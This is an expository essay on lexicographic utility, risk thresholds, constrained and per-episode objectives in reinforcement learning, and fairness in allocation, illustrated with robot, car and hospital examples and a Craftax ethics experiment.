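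If she ranks lives strictly first, no level of risk makes her indifferent between the gamble and arriving late. She prefers the gamble when the chance of a death is zero, because she is then certain to arrive on time, but she prefers arriving late when there is any chance of a death, however small.

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed what follows from completeness, transitivity and independence without continuity. Each outcome's utility is then a list of numbers, which is finite if there are finitely many outcomes. The value of a lottery is also a list, with each entry averaged over the lottery's outcomes and weighted by their probabilities, and lists are compared lexicographically. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers the special case in which the list has one entry.

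Hausner's lists need no ethical weight. The ranking stays the same if we multiply an entry by the same positive number in every list, or if we add a fixed multiple of a higher-ranked entry to a lower-ranked one in every list. Switching from minutes to seconds, which sent the robot through the crowd, would therefore not change the ranking.

Setting the value of a death at minus infinity does not achieve the same effect with a single number, as Martin Smith (2025) explains in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. Suppose a doctor has three drugs that would cure a fatal disease but have a 20 per cent, a 1 per cent and a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient. Any positive chance multiplied by minus infinity is minus infinity, so all three drugs tie. With lists, the first entries are −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001, so the third drug ranks highest.

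### A reward in two parts

Hausner's theorem concerns single choices. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extended it to agents that act step by step. They add an axiom called *memorylessness*, by which each event either leaves the ranking of possible futures as it was or makes all futures equally good. An event of the second kind is terminal, since nothing after it matters. They prove that preferences satisfy this axiom and Hausner's three if and only if utilities have the form

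$$u(e\cdot\tau) = r(e) + \Gamma(e)\,u(\tau)$$

Here $e$ is the next event, $\tau$ is everything after it, and $r(e)$ is a list of rewards. The matrix $\Gamma(e)$ replaces the discount factor. It can let a higher-ranked entry affect a lower-ranked one, but never the reverse. Using lists removes the need for weights, but the case of the robot that owes somebody an apology still requires a record of the past, because bumping into her reverses the ranking of two futures.

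The theorem doesn't determine how long the lists are, so Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called "Safety First". Under this axiom, one outcome is so bad that any gamble with a positive chance of it is worse than every gamble with no chance of it. If continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, two entries are enough. The catastrophe has the utility (−1, 0), and a safe outcome has (0, its ordinary utility). The expected value of the first entry is minus the probability of catastrophe, so the agent minimizes that probability and uses ordinary utility only to break ties.

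In this model, a catastrophe also cancels any ordinary reward earned before it and makes everything afterwards irrelevant. A robot that has just run somebody over ends with (−1, 0) whatever it does next, so it has no reason to call an ambulance or avoid a second pedestrian. Subtracting 1 for each death would give it a reason. That reward fits the general theorem but not "Safety First", which treats all catastrophes as equally bad.

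Somebody also has to decide what counts as a catastrophe. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, examines a nearly identical two-part utility that other philosophers have proposed for public policy. Suppose a government counts 1,000 intensive-care patients as a catastrophe but would accept 999 for a large enough economic gain. All its health advisers except the least reliable one agree that without a lockdown there will be at most 999. He says there will be 1,000. Because he might be right, the government has to lock down at any economic cost, although one more patient makes little difference. Stefánsson argues that leaving the threshold vague doesn't help, because the rule then leads either to cyclical choices or to situations in which it permits no option.

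Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite lexicographic MDP, like an ordinary MDP, has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. A *constrained MDP*, in which the agent maximises one expected return while keeping others within limits, may have no such policy. If the agent in the town square may jostle at most five people on average, its best policy is to choose its route at random each day, going straight across with probability 5/8 and round the outside with probability 3/8. This gives averages of 7 for delivery and −5 for people, while no deterministic policy within the limit gets more than 5 for delivery.

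The best policy under a constraint can also depend on where the robot tends to start. Suppose the robot may jostle an average of at most four people per trip, and every trip starts at the north gate, where going straight across jostles eight. The robot can then go straight across half the time. If half of its trips instead start at a south gate, where there is nobody to jostle, it can go straight across every time it starts from the north gate. People at the north gate would hardly accept the trips from the south gate as a reason to jostle them twice as often. Constraints have these effects because, unlike a lexicographic order, they violate independence.

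The proof about lexicographic MDPs assumes that every entry of the list is discounted. The two-part safety reward doesn't meet this condition because it counts a catastrophe in full however late it comes. Discounting catastrophes would bring back the gas valve problem, where the robot's choice depended on when people would die. For tasks with a fixed time limit, the result holds without discounting, provided the state includes the time left.

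### When every act carries a risk

Suppose a self-driving car can take its passenger home by a ten-minute route with a 0.0001 risk of a fatal crash, or by a ten-hour route with a risk of 0.0000999. With time in minutes, the utilities are roughly (−0.0001, −10) and (−0.0000999, −600). If the first entry outranks the second, the car takes the ten-hour route. The difference in risk is one in ten million, so to prevent one crash, ten million passengers would each have to lose nine hours and fifty minutes, or about 11,000 years in total.

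The passenger's time matters only if two routes have exactly the same risk. A car that has to estimate risk will almost never find such a tie, so small errors in the estimates would determine the route and her time would have no influence.

In moral philosophy, this objection comes from Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), which raised it against absolute duties. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) shows that it applies to anything that takes strict priority over something else. One example is Derek Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. If any chance of a new masterpiece also takes priority, all charitable money should go to training artists, and none to people whose lives are barely worth living.

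Huemer considers three ways to extend a strict priority to risky acts. If every risk counts, an absolute duty to keep promises forbids everything, since any act might break a promise one has forgotten. If only certainty counts, the duty never applies, because hardly anything is certain. The third option is to count only risks above some threshold of probability. A lexicographic agent counts every risk but can still act, because it may always take the least risky act available. However, it sacrifices every other goal to minimize that risk. In Martin Smith's example, driving to the pharmacy for a friend with a headache has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing somebody, so the agent has to stay at home, however many friends have headaches.

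Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be uncommon. One possible use they suggest is keeping an AI system inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. This seems a better fit than driving, because if the designer's model contains many policies with no chance of escape, they all tie on the first entry and can be ranked by the second.

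### Ignoring small risks

Most people drive to the pharmacy without thinking about the pedestrians they might kill, which suggests ignoring very small risks. *Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) combines lists of utilities with a probability threshold below which risks are ignored, and Martin Smith builds the threshold into the decision rule. One drops every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and compares the lists as before. With a threshold of 1 in 5,000, the car ignores the crash risk on both routes and gets its passenger home in ten minutes, but it still won't accept a certain death, however much time that would save.

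But a car that makes the ten-minute trip 10,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of at least one fatal crash, and it ignores the risk every time. Jackson and Smith's own example involves two skiers, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people unless you shoot him. You believe it is right to shoot a murderer and absolutely wrong to shoot an innocent person, one who doesn't realise what he is doing. Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent and each skier has a 9 per cent chance of being innocent. You may shoot either one, but if you shoot both, the chance that at least one was innocent is 17 per cent.

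Applying the threshold to a whole series of acts avoids this inconsistency but forbids too much. In Huemer's example, courts convict only when the chance of innocence is 1 in 10,000. A million convictions will still include about a hundred innocent people, and the chance of convicting at least one is practically 100 per cent, so the threshold would rule out criminal justice in any large country. Limiting the risk to each person separately is worse. Under a 10 per cent limit, a soldier may not shoot one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being a civilian, but he may let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, since each inhabitant faces a risk of only 10 per cent.

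Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, defends the threshold by treating each skier as a separate choice, even for a marksman who could hit both with one bullet. If both acts are permissible, so is the pair. Tarsney admits the odd consequence that you may shoot both skiers with one bullet only if you could also have shot them separately. When the only possible shot hits both or neither, there is just one choice, and its risk of 17 per cent exceeds the threshold.

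Tarsney also answers the complaint that any threshold is arbitrary. Suppose you have a ticket for a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. From worst to best, the possible outcomes are breaking a promise, painting when you hadn't promised, watching the game when you hadn't promised, and keeping a promise. If the chance that you promised is at least a half, painting gives you at least as good a chance as the game of reaching each level, and a better chance of reaching some, so the argument rules out the game. Below a half, the game has the better chance of reaching the third level, and the argument no longer rules it out. The argument doesn't require anyone to say how bad a broken promise is, but it therefore sets the same threshold for telling a white lie and punishing an innocent person. A judge could sentence someone who has a 49 per cent chance of being innocent.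 Tarsney replies that stricter principles may also apply.

If a reinforcement learner ignores outcomes below a probability threshold, its choices also depend on what counts as one outcome. In an example adapted from Martin Smith's, a pile of 100 million painkillers contains ten poisoned pills, and the threshold is 1 in 50 million. The chance of handing your friend a poisoned pill is 1 in 10 million, so the rule counts it. But if each poisoned pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 100 million and the rule ignores them all. If each harmless pill is also a separate outcome, the rule ignores every possible result of handing one over and provides no basis for a choice. The same problem arises when time is divided. In another of Smith's examples, an hour in a quarantine ward carries an 80 per cent chance of infection, but the chance for any one second averages 1 in 4,500. A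 designer who applied a threshold of 1 in 1,000 at every time step could make the learner ignore the danger by choosing shorter steps.

Martin Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that are abnormal instead of improbable. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive with a sober driver and sound brakes would need one, but drawing a poisoned pill from a pile known to contain some would not, however large the pile. Dividing an outcome more finely doesn't make it more abnormal, so splitting a risk into many improbable outcomes is no longer a reason to ignore it. But the rule can exclude a crash while counting a poisoned pill that is thousands of times less likely. The designer would also need a measure of abnormality, which an MDP doesn't contain.

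### Slack and limits

*Slack* relaxes the top objective without ignoring any risk. The agent finds the lowest risk it can achieve, keeps every policy within a fixed margin of it, and chooses among these by the second objective. Shakerinava and colleagues cite a 2015 algorithm of this kind by Kyle Wray and colleagues. With a margin of 1.5 in ten million, the car can take the ten-minute route. Slack preserves the judgement that one should stay close to the safest option even when every option is dangerous. In the case of the doctor's three drugs, a threshold for ignoring risks would not help to choose between risks of 20 and 1 per cent.

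Allowing a margin above the lowest achievable risk can make the car's choices inconsistent. Suppose a nine-minute route is added, and the crash risks of the ten-hour, ten-minute and nine-minute routes are 999, 1,000 and 1,001 in ten million. The nine-minute route is outside the margin, so the car takes the ten-minute route. If roadworks then close the ten-hour route, the lowest achievable risk rises to 1,000 in ten million, which brings the nine-minute route within the margin, and the car takes it. Closing a route the car was not going to use has made it take a riskier one. No single ranking of the routes can explain both choices, because the closure reverses the order of the ten-minute and nine-minute routes.

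A fixed limit on expected harm, as in a constrained MDP, stays the same when a road closes. It also handles cumulative risk better, because it applies to the whole policy. If the designer allows one expected crash in 20,000 trips, the ten-minute route is too dangerous to use every time, even if she divides the trips into smaller parts. This preserves the judgement that a robot may do only so much harm.

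However, harm below the limit is not penalized. With a limit of 0.0001 per trip, the car chooses the ten-minute route over a risk-free eleven-minute one. Lowering the limit to zero would fix this wherever a risk-free route exists. Shakerinava and colleagues give a path-planning example in which a zero limit and a lexicographic order both take the agent around a danger zone, while a penalty for risk lets it cut through. But if every route has some risk, a zero limit leaves the car with no permissible policy, so the designer has to choose a positive limit.

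### A very large finite weight

Huemer's own solution is to give up strict priority. If a wrong that is certain to happen has weight $W$, a probability $p$ of it has weight $p \times W$. Suppose a fatal crash counts as much as a billion lost minutes, or about 1,900 years. The extra risk on the ten-minute route then counts as much as 100 lost minutes, which is less than the 590 the route saves. With a finite weight, every difference in risk counts, unlike with a threshold, slack or a limit, but a negligible difference can't override everything else. Wrongs of different gravity also still call for different degrees of caution.

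The weight must not be too large, though. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for a weight that makes the most ethical policy optimal. If "most ethical" means least likely to kill, the weight here has to exceed 590 divided by 0.0000001, or 5.9 billion minutes, and the car takes the ten-hour route again. A finite weight therefore answers the objection only if the designer gives up the guarantee that the most ethical policy is optimal.

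She gives up the conviction that no gain could be great enough. In *Another thought on consequentializing*, Pruss (2022) shows that a weight that is enormous but finite also causes trouble. Suppose it is wrong to violate some moral constraint even to save a million lives, so that a violation counts as worse than a million deaths. You can now save ten thousand people by an act that you think has a 1 per cent chance of violating the constraint. One per cent of more than a million is more than ten thousand, so you have to let them die, which Pruss thinks is surely wrong. A smaller weight would let you save them, but it would also permit an act that is certain to violate the constraint in order to save fewer than a million people. With any finite weight, it takes a hundred times as many lives to justify a sure violation as to justify a 1 per cent risk of one.

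Tarsney thinks such a view loses most of what was distinctive about duties. Huemer replies that rights can still be outweighed only in extreme circumstances under this view, and he doubts that any evidence favors the absolute version over this one.

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) argue in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* that ordinary expected utility can accommodate absolutism. One way, which Martin Smith describes, is to cap the total badness of the lesser harm. Let one headache count as −1, two as −1.5, three as −1.75 and so on, so that no number of headaches reaches −2. If a death counts as −2,000, preventing any number of headaches would not justify a certain death or even a 1 in 1,000 chance of one, but preventing a single headache would justify any risk below 1 in 2,000. These values satisfy continuity and still allow the friend to get her painkillers.

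The drawback is that the tenth person's headache counts about one five-hundredth as much as the first person's, although it hurts just as much. If the agent avoids this by considering each headache on its own, small risks add up again, and 2,000 trips to the pharmacy at just under the permitted risk have about a 63 per cent chance of killing somebody. An ordinary discounted reward has the same kind of ceiling. With a discount factor of 0.5, a headache at every step for ever adds up to −2, by the same series as above. A large enough finite penalty for a death now therefore outranks any number of future headaches, but only because discounting makes the later ones count for almost nothing.

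## Averages, single episodes and separate persons

Suppose two delivery robots each jostle one person per trip on average. The first jostles one person on every trip, while the second jostles nobody on nine trips out of ten and ten people on the tenth. If the reward subtracts a fixed amount for each jostle, both robots receive the same average penalty, however large that amount is, because the second robot's nine clean trips offset its bad one. A designer who wants at most one jostle on any trip would accept only the first robot.

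### Scoring the average or each episode

One complete run of a task, such as a single trip, is an *episode*. Let $\mathbf{G}$ be the list of an episode's total rewards, one for each objective, and let $u$ be the rule that turns such a list into a score. The *average criterion* averages the totals over many episodes and scores the result. The *per-episode criterion* scores each episode and then averages the scores. (The literature calls them SER and ESR, for "scalarised expected returns" and "expected scalarised returns".)

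$$V_{\text{average}} = u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]), \qquad V_{\text{per-episode}} = \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})]$$

If $u$ is a weighted sum, the two criteria always agree:

$$\mathbb{E}[w_1 G_1 + w_2 G_2] = w_1\,\mathbb{E}[G_1] + w_2\,\mathbb{E}[G_2]$$

The average and per-episode criteria can differ only if $u$ is non-linear, as it is when it sets a limit. Let $u$ be 1 for at most one jostle and 0 for more. Both robots average exactly one jostle, so both score 1 under the average criterion. Under the per-episode criterion, the first still scores 1, but the second scores 0.9. Both would satisfy the constraint in a constrained MDP, which limits expected harm.

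The per-episode criterion can also favour the robot that concentrates its harm on one trip. If the designer tolerates no jostling, the robot that jostles once on every trip fails every time and scores 0, while the one that jostles ten times on one trip in ten scores 0.9. The designer has to decide how bad each pattern is compared with the other before she can use the criterion to express that judgement.

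Per-episode scoring seems right when each episode affects a different person. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a treatment plan that trades a cure against side effects, where each patient cares about her own outcome, not the average over all patients. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes a third option, scoring every time step separately. This suits combinations that are dangerous at a particular moment, such as driving fast while close to a pedestrian.

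The choice of what counts as an episode can matter as much as the choice of criterion. If the second robot's bad trip lasts ten minutes and it jostles one person every minute, it breaks a limit of one jostle per trip but keeps to a limit of one per minute. Thresholds for ignoring small risks had the same weakness, since a designer could get under them by dividing time into shorter periods.

### An experiment in a survival game

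Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested whether the choice of criterion changes what agents learn. They used Craftax, a game in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools and tries to stay alive, and added three dilemmas:

- *No Killing*: cows, bats and snails are easy food, but killing one is a violation. The agent can grow plants instead.
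- *Sustainability*: wood is valuable, but each unit the agent takes beyond the eighth in an episode is a violation.
- *Proportional Force*: killing a hostile creature is a violation if it was more than five tiles away.

They compared four ways of training. One subtracts 10 points per violation and, in some versions, ends the episode at the first or the fourth violation. Another multiplies the penalty by a fixed weight, from 0.1 to 10, and adds it to the game score. The constraint method limits the average number of violations per episode and adjusts the penalty during training to meet that limit. The last method applies the per-episode criterion to the score

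$$u = \sigma\bigl(12\,(k + 0.5 - v)\bigr)\,R - c\,v$$

where $R$ is the game score for the episode, $v$ is the number of violations and $k$ is the number tolerated. The function $\sigma$ is close to 1 when its input is well above zero and close to 0 when it is well below. With $k = 1$, an agent that commits one violation keeps over 99 per cent of its game score, and an agent that commits two keeps less than 1 per cent. Each violation also costs $c$, which is 1 when the rule tolerates some violations and 10 when it tolerates none.

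Standard learning algorithms need a reward at every step, but this score depends on the whole episode. Singh and colleagues therefore reward the agent at each step with the change in its score, much as Bowling and colleagues did with the utility of a history, so the rewards add up to the score for the episode. Suppose $k = 1$ and the agent has 20 points. Its first kill lowers its score by about 1 point. A second lowers it by about 21, because it wipes out nearly everything the agent has earned, and a third lowers it by about 1 again. Since the reward for the same act depends on what came before, the agent also needs to observe its running totals.

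The study consisted of 183 training runs, with three random seeds for each setting. Thirty used fixed penalties or none, 45 used linear weights, 36 used the constraint, and 72 tested the per-episode method and its controls. Without any ethical penalty, agents averaged 37.1 points and killed a harmless creature in 95 per cent of No Killing episodes. Every method lost 5 to 6 points, or about 16 per cent, in bringing violations close to zero. The four methods were indistinguishable on mean score and mean violations. The researchers expected this, because weighted sums can already reach the best available averages.

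They then compared No Killing agents with similar mean scores, over about 2,400 episodes each. The last column gives the average number of kills in the worst tenth of episodes.

| Method | Mean score | Episodes with a kill | Episodes with more than one | Kills in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode, one violation tolerated | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Constraint, average of 0.5 | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
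| Linear, weight 0.1 | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |

Singh and colleagues call the comparison generous to the linear method because that agent has the highest score. But it got that score partly by killing more often, which would increase the kills in its worst episodes under any criterion. Another linear agent is better evidence because it scored 32.9, less than the per-episode agent, and its worst tenth of episodes still averaged 1.18 kills. A control agent with linear weights and the same running totals scored 32.5 and averaged 1.12 kills in its worst tenth, which suggests that the objective, not the extra information, made the difference.

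In No Killing, the per-episode agent has only a small advantage over the constrained agent, and the animals don't obviously benefit from it. The per-episode agent killed about 56 animals per hundred episodes, and the constrained agent killed about 49. With three seeds, the difference may be due to chance, but an objective that barely penalizes the first kill in each episode gives the agent little incentive to avoid it.

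The gap was much larger in Sustainability. At a mean score of about 34.5, the per-episode agent averaged 1.14 violations in its worst tenth of episodes, and the constrained agent averaged 3.73. The per-episode agent exceeded one violation in 10 per cent of episodes, and the constrained agent did so in 55 per cent. But the per-episode agent had little incentive to use its allowance, because each violation gained it only about 1.1 points and carried a penalty of 1. In No Killing, the gain was about 2.5. One linear weight also produced better averages in Sustainability, and one training run failed.

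Controlling bad episodes more tightly did not clearly lower the score. In No Killing, the per-episode agent scored 2.9 points less than the unconstrained agent and the constrained agent 2.7 less, well within the uncertainty. Raising the kill limit from one to two to four did not improve the mean score, which went from 34.2 to 34.0 to 33.2, while kills in the worst tenth rose from 1.04 to 1.50 to 2.10.

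Singh and colleagues also tried replacing the formula with a neural network. They fitted it to pairs of episodes ranked by their own rule, so at best it could reproduce that rule. It failed in Proportional Force, where even unconstrained agents hardly ever struck first and no episode in the data had more than one violation. At a game score of 40, the network gave −21.9 to an episode with three violations and −26.2 to an episode with one, so it ranked the worse episode higher. Agents trained with the network were no safer than those trained with the formula and scored about 1.5 points lower, though the difference in score is smaller than the uncertainty.

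All these results come from one game and three seeds per setting. Proportional Force measures threat by distance alone, so killing an archer who is shooting from six tiles away counts as a violation. The rewards add up exactly to the episode's score only without discounting. The main runs used a discount factor of 0.99, which worsened the No Killing results by about 3 points but improved the Sustainability results.

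The researchers write that under their objective other episodes can't make up for a violating one. That is too strong, because the per-episode criterion still averages the scores. With $k = 1$, an agent that earns 34 points and kills once in every episode has a score of about 32.9. A second agent earns 34.5 points per episode, but kills once in 99 of every 100 episodes and twice in the other. Its average is about 33.1, so it ranks higher under the objective, because the extra half point in each of the 99 episodes outweighs the violation in the other.

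### One reward for each person

Singh and colleagues defend per-episode scoring on the ground that good conduct in one episode doesn't undo harm in another. But good conduct doesn't undo harm within the same episode either. Sparing one cow doesn't help a cow the agent has already killed, whether or not the game restarts in between. The patient's case is different because the morally important boundary is between people, and the episode contains everything that happens to one person.

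Philosophers call this boundary the *separateness of persons*. Going to the dentist makes sense because the person who suffers now benefits later. John Rawls objected that utilitarianism extends this reasoning to society as a whole and so "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Robert Nozick added that someone sacrificed for others gets nothing in return. The essay *separateness of persons*, which the philosopher Richard Chappell co-wrote, replies that taxing the rich to help the poor also imposes a cost without compensation, yet few people think such taxation is always wrong.

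The essay takes more seriously the worry that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable. Connie has two poisoned people to treat and enough antidote for one. If she is as indifferent between them as she would be between a twenty-dollar note and two tens, she has missed something. Chappell answers that each person's welfare is a separate good, so Connie should feel torn and should regret the loss even when she has chosen correctly. A multi-objective reward can represent part of this by giving each person a separate entry, but once the designer adds up the entries, the agent cannot tell from the total whom it failed.

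*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the effect of adding up rewards. A delivery company trains an agent to maximise completed deliveries, and service to some districts collapses. The engineers raise the weights for those districts, and the agent neglects others instead. An equally weighted sum ranks a policy that gives two customers 10 and 0 above one that gives them 4 each. Fan and colleagues prefer *Nash welfare*, which multiplies the customers' totals and, for two people, takes the square root. It gives the first policy 0 and the second 4.

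Some critics go further and refuse to add up small benefits to many people. In a case by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, rescuing Jones from an hour of severe pain in a television transmitter room would interrupt a football match, and it seems not to matter how many people are watching. But Derek Parfit showed that such choices can each look right on their own and together leave everyone worse off. In his example, a community of just over a million people follows a rule that one more year of life for one person always comes before one more minute for each of the others. If the community applies the rule once for each member, everybody gains a year, but choosing the minutes every time would have given everybody about two years.

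### Fair chances and fair outcomes

Under Harsanyi's theorem, a group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The economist Peter Diamond replied in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967) with a case in which the sum seems to leave out fairness. In Epstein and Segal's version, from *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992), a government has one indivisible good and two people, A and B, with equal claims to it. It can give the good to A or toss a coin to decide who gets it. The sum of expected benefits is 1 either way, but many people think the coin toss is better because it gives B a chance.

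Courts have taken this view too. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped throw passengers overboard from an overloaded longboat, and the judge at his trial held that the victims should have been chosen by lot. The judge also thought that lots guard against partiality, which is a reason to use them even if one doesn't care about chances for their own sake.

No per-episode score can favour the coin for the sake of fair chances if it looks only at who ends up with the good. Let $W$ be any rule that treats A and B alike, so that $W(1,0) = W(0,1)$. The coin then scores

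$$\tfrac{1}{2}W(1,0) + \tfrac{1}{2}W(0,1) = W(1,0)$$

which is the same as giving the good to A outright. A non-linear function of the averages does favour the coin. Multiplying the two people's average benefits gives 1 × 0 = 0 for the gift and ½ × ½ = ¼ for the coin.

Limiting actual harm requires a score for each episode. A function of averages cannot distinguish between the two robots that jostle one person per trip on average, because their averages are the same. A designer who wants both fair chances and a limit on what happens in each episode needs to score both the averages and the individual episodes.

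Epstein and Segal work out what a concern for fair chances implies. They assume that society prefers whatever is better for somebody and worse for nobody, and that its preferences are continuous. They also assume that if two lotteries are equally good for society, mixing them one-third to two-thirds is as good as mixing them the other way round. Their last assumption is that if two lotteries are equally good for society but one person prefers the first and another the second, tossing a coin between them is better than either. These assumptions hold exactly when society maximises a certain kind of quadratic function of people's expected utilities. A simple version squares the average expected utility and subtracts a multiple of the variance between people. The gift and the coin have the same average, but only the gift has variance.

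Measuring fairness on averages and measuring it in each episode can also lead to opposite choices. Suppose a robot can toss a coin to give one of two people a full share, or give each of them slightly less than half. Nash welfare applied to the averages is 0.5 for the coin toss and slightly less for the even split. Applied to each outcome, it is 0 for the coin toss, since one person always gets nothing, and still slightly less than 0.5 for the even split. Fan and colleagues use this example to defend the per-episode criterion, because they don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every episode.

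Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, take the opposite view. They argue that maximising expected welfare can't guarantee fair treatment, because welfare functions are non-linear, and that one has to maximise the welfare of expected returns instead. But the non-linearity shows only that the two criteria differ. Which one is fair depends on whether people are owed an equal prospect or an equal result.

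Fairness before an outcome is known can differ greatly from fairness afterwards. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) describes an allocation of uncertain goods in which nobody envies anyone else's prospects beforehand, but the probability that nobody envies anyone afterwards is 0.0099. In another allocation, someone does envy another person's prospects beforehand, but the probability that nobody envies anyone afterwards is 0.99. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) draws the same distinction for choosing the site of a facility, where one can minimise either the highest expected cost to anyone or the expected cost to whoever ends up worst off. If two villages are ten kilometres apart, tossing a coin to decide which gets a clinic gives each an expected journey of five kilometres, the same as a clinic halfway between them, but the village that loses the toss has to travel ten.

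The best policy is easier to compute under the average criterion. Fan and colleagues prove that, even when nothing in the environment is random, finding a policy whose Nash welfare is close enough to the best possible is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast algorithm for it. The difficulty comes from goods that cannot be divided, which the agent may have to hand out one at a time. Under the average criterion, the agent can instead divide the chances of getting a good as finely as it likes, and there are efficient ways to find the best policy.

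Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, combines the two demands:

$$V = \delta\,U(\mathbb{E}[x]) + (1-\delta)\,\mathbb{E}[U(x)]$$

The list $x$ holds what each person gets, and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much fair chances matter compared with fair outcomes. Someone has to choose $\delta$, as with an ethical weight. Saito has in mind partly self-interested people, such as a man who finds one Super Bowl ticket and wonders whether to toss a coin with his brother for it. In one experiment he cites, 60 people could take a euro, give it to the Red Cross, or let an even lottery decide, and a quarter chose the lottery. For an impartial robot, let $U$ be the smaller of two people's shares. A coin toss for a whole share is then worth $\delta/2$, and giving each person 0.4 for certain is worth 0.4, so the robot tosses the coin only if $\delta$ is above 0.8.

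### Harsanyi's replies

The strict per-outcome view can favour an option that everyone affected likes less, a problem that Harsanyi's weighted sum avoids. Suppose a hospital robot has one dose of a medicine and two patients who need it. It can toss a coin for the dose, which gives each patient a 50 per cent chance of a cure. Or it can try to stretch the dose, which has a 45 per cent chance of curing both patients and otherwise cures neither. If the robot scores each outcome by how the worse-off patient does, the coin toss scores 0 and stretching the dose scores 0.45, so the robot stretches the dose even though both patients would prefer the coin toss.

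The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* warns designers of this danger. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to base an AI's goals on what humanity would want on reflection.) It argues that equality is good only because people are averse to risk, and that their utilities already reflect this. An AI with an extra term for equality might therefore make a choice that everybody opposes. This is a strong objection to scoring outcomes by their equality, but not to Diamond's coin. A function that increases with each person's expected utility never picks a policy that is worse for everybody, and it picks the coin in the hospital example, although it violates the independence axiom.

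Harsanyi thought that giving up independence leads to absurdity. If fairness requires a coin toss between A and B, and A wins, the same reasoning seems to require another toss, and so on forever. Epstein and Segal answer that A and B no longer have equal claims after the first toss, because B has had a fair chance and lost.

Their example shows why an agent needs to remember this. One indivisible unit of health and two units of money must be allocated between two people. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. Social welfare is the product of the two people's expected utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, which gives each an expected utility of 7 and a product of 49. Giving both units of money to whoever loses the toss would give each an expected utility of 6.5 and a product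 of about 42.

If the first person wins the health and society then multiplies utilities afresh, keeping to the plan scores 12 × 2 = 24 and giving the loser all the money scores 10 × 3 = 30, so society breaks its own plan. To stay consistent, it has to add a term for the chances each person had. With utilities $u_1$ and $u_2$, the updated score is $u_1u_2 + 12u_1 + 2u_2$, which gives 172 for keeping to the plan and 156 for breaking it. A robot that maximised fairness from the present moment onwards, with no record of the toss, would make the same mistake of breaking the plan.

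Harsanyi also asked why an official lottery should be fairer than the lottery of birth, which has already distributed talents and health at random. Epstein and Segal agree that society needn't hold another lottery if the natural one was fair. They point out that simply adding up utilities has strange results here too. Suppose organ transplants cost nothing and carried no risk. If someone's kidneys failed, a utilitarian would be indifferent between doing nothing and forcing a randomly chosen stranger to swap kidneys with that person. In Epstein and Segal's view, the swap makes things worse because the natural lottery has already taken place.

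This answer depends on when people had equal claims, and their theory doesn't specify that starting point. A country that drafts the green-eyed man instead of the blue-eyed one can hardly expect him to accept that he had a fair chance before his eye color was determined. A hospital robot has the same problem if one patient lost last week's draw for a different treatment.

A defender of expected reward can instead grant that lotteries are fairer and count the fairness as part of the outcome, as consequentialisers do with broken promises. Getting a kidney through a fair draw is then a better outcome than getting it because a robot picked you. If the state includes whether the robot drew lots, the reward can be 1 for the transplant plus 0.1 for holding a draw. The lottery is then worth 1.1 and a direct choice is worth 1, so expected reward favours the lottery without a non-linear score.

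But the size of the bonus also affects patients whose claims are unequal. Suppose the bonus is 0.1, and one patient would gain 1 from the kidney and the other 0.85. An even draw has an expected benefit of 0.925, and the bonus raises it to 1.025, so the robot draws lots instead of giving the kidney to the patient who would gain more. With this bonus, it draws lots whenever the patients' benefits differ by less than 0.2.

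## Values that cannot be compared

A designer who sets a fairness bonus at 0.1 assumes she can weigh a fair draw against any difference in benefit. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness axiom extends this assumption to every pair of options, so that either one is better or they are equally good.

Suppose a care robot has to choose a daily routine for a frail man who loves walking alone. Plan A lets him go into town by himself, and plan B has him walk in the garden with the robot. The designer scores each plan on independence and safety, in that order, giving A = (3, 1) and B = (1, 3).

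People can still rank plans even though independence and safety have no common unit. A plan worth (3, 3) would be better than both of the other plans. The ranking can be obvious even when each option is better in some respect. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. The choice is easy, even though the cake is better in one respect, its pleasant taste.

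Two options are *incomparable* if neither is better and they aren't equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* instead calls such options incommensurable and keeps "incomparable" for a narrower class. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, complains that philosophers have used "incommensurable" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Whether any options are incomparable is a separate question from whether values share a unit, and needs its own argument.

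### The small-improvement argument

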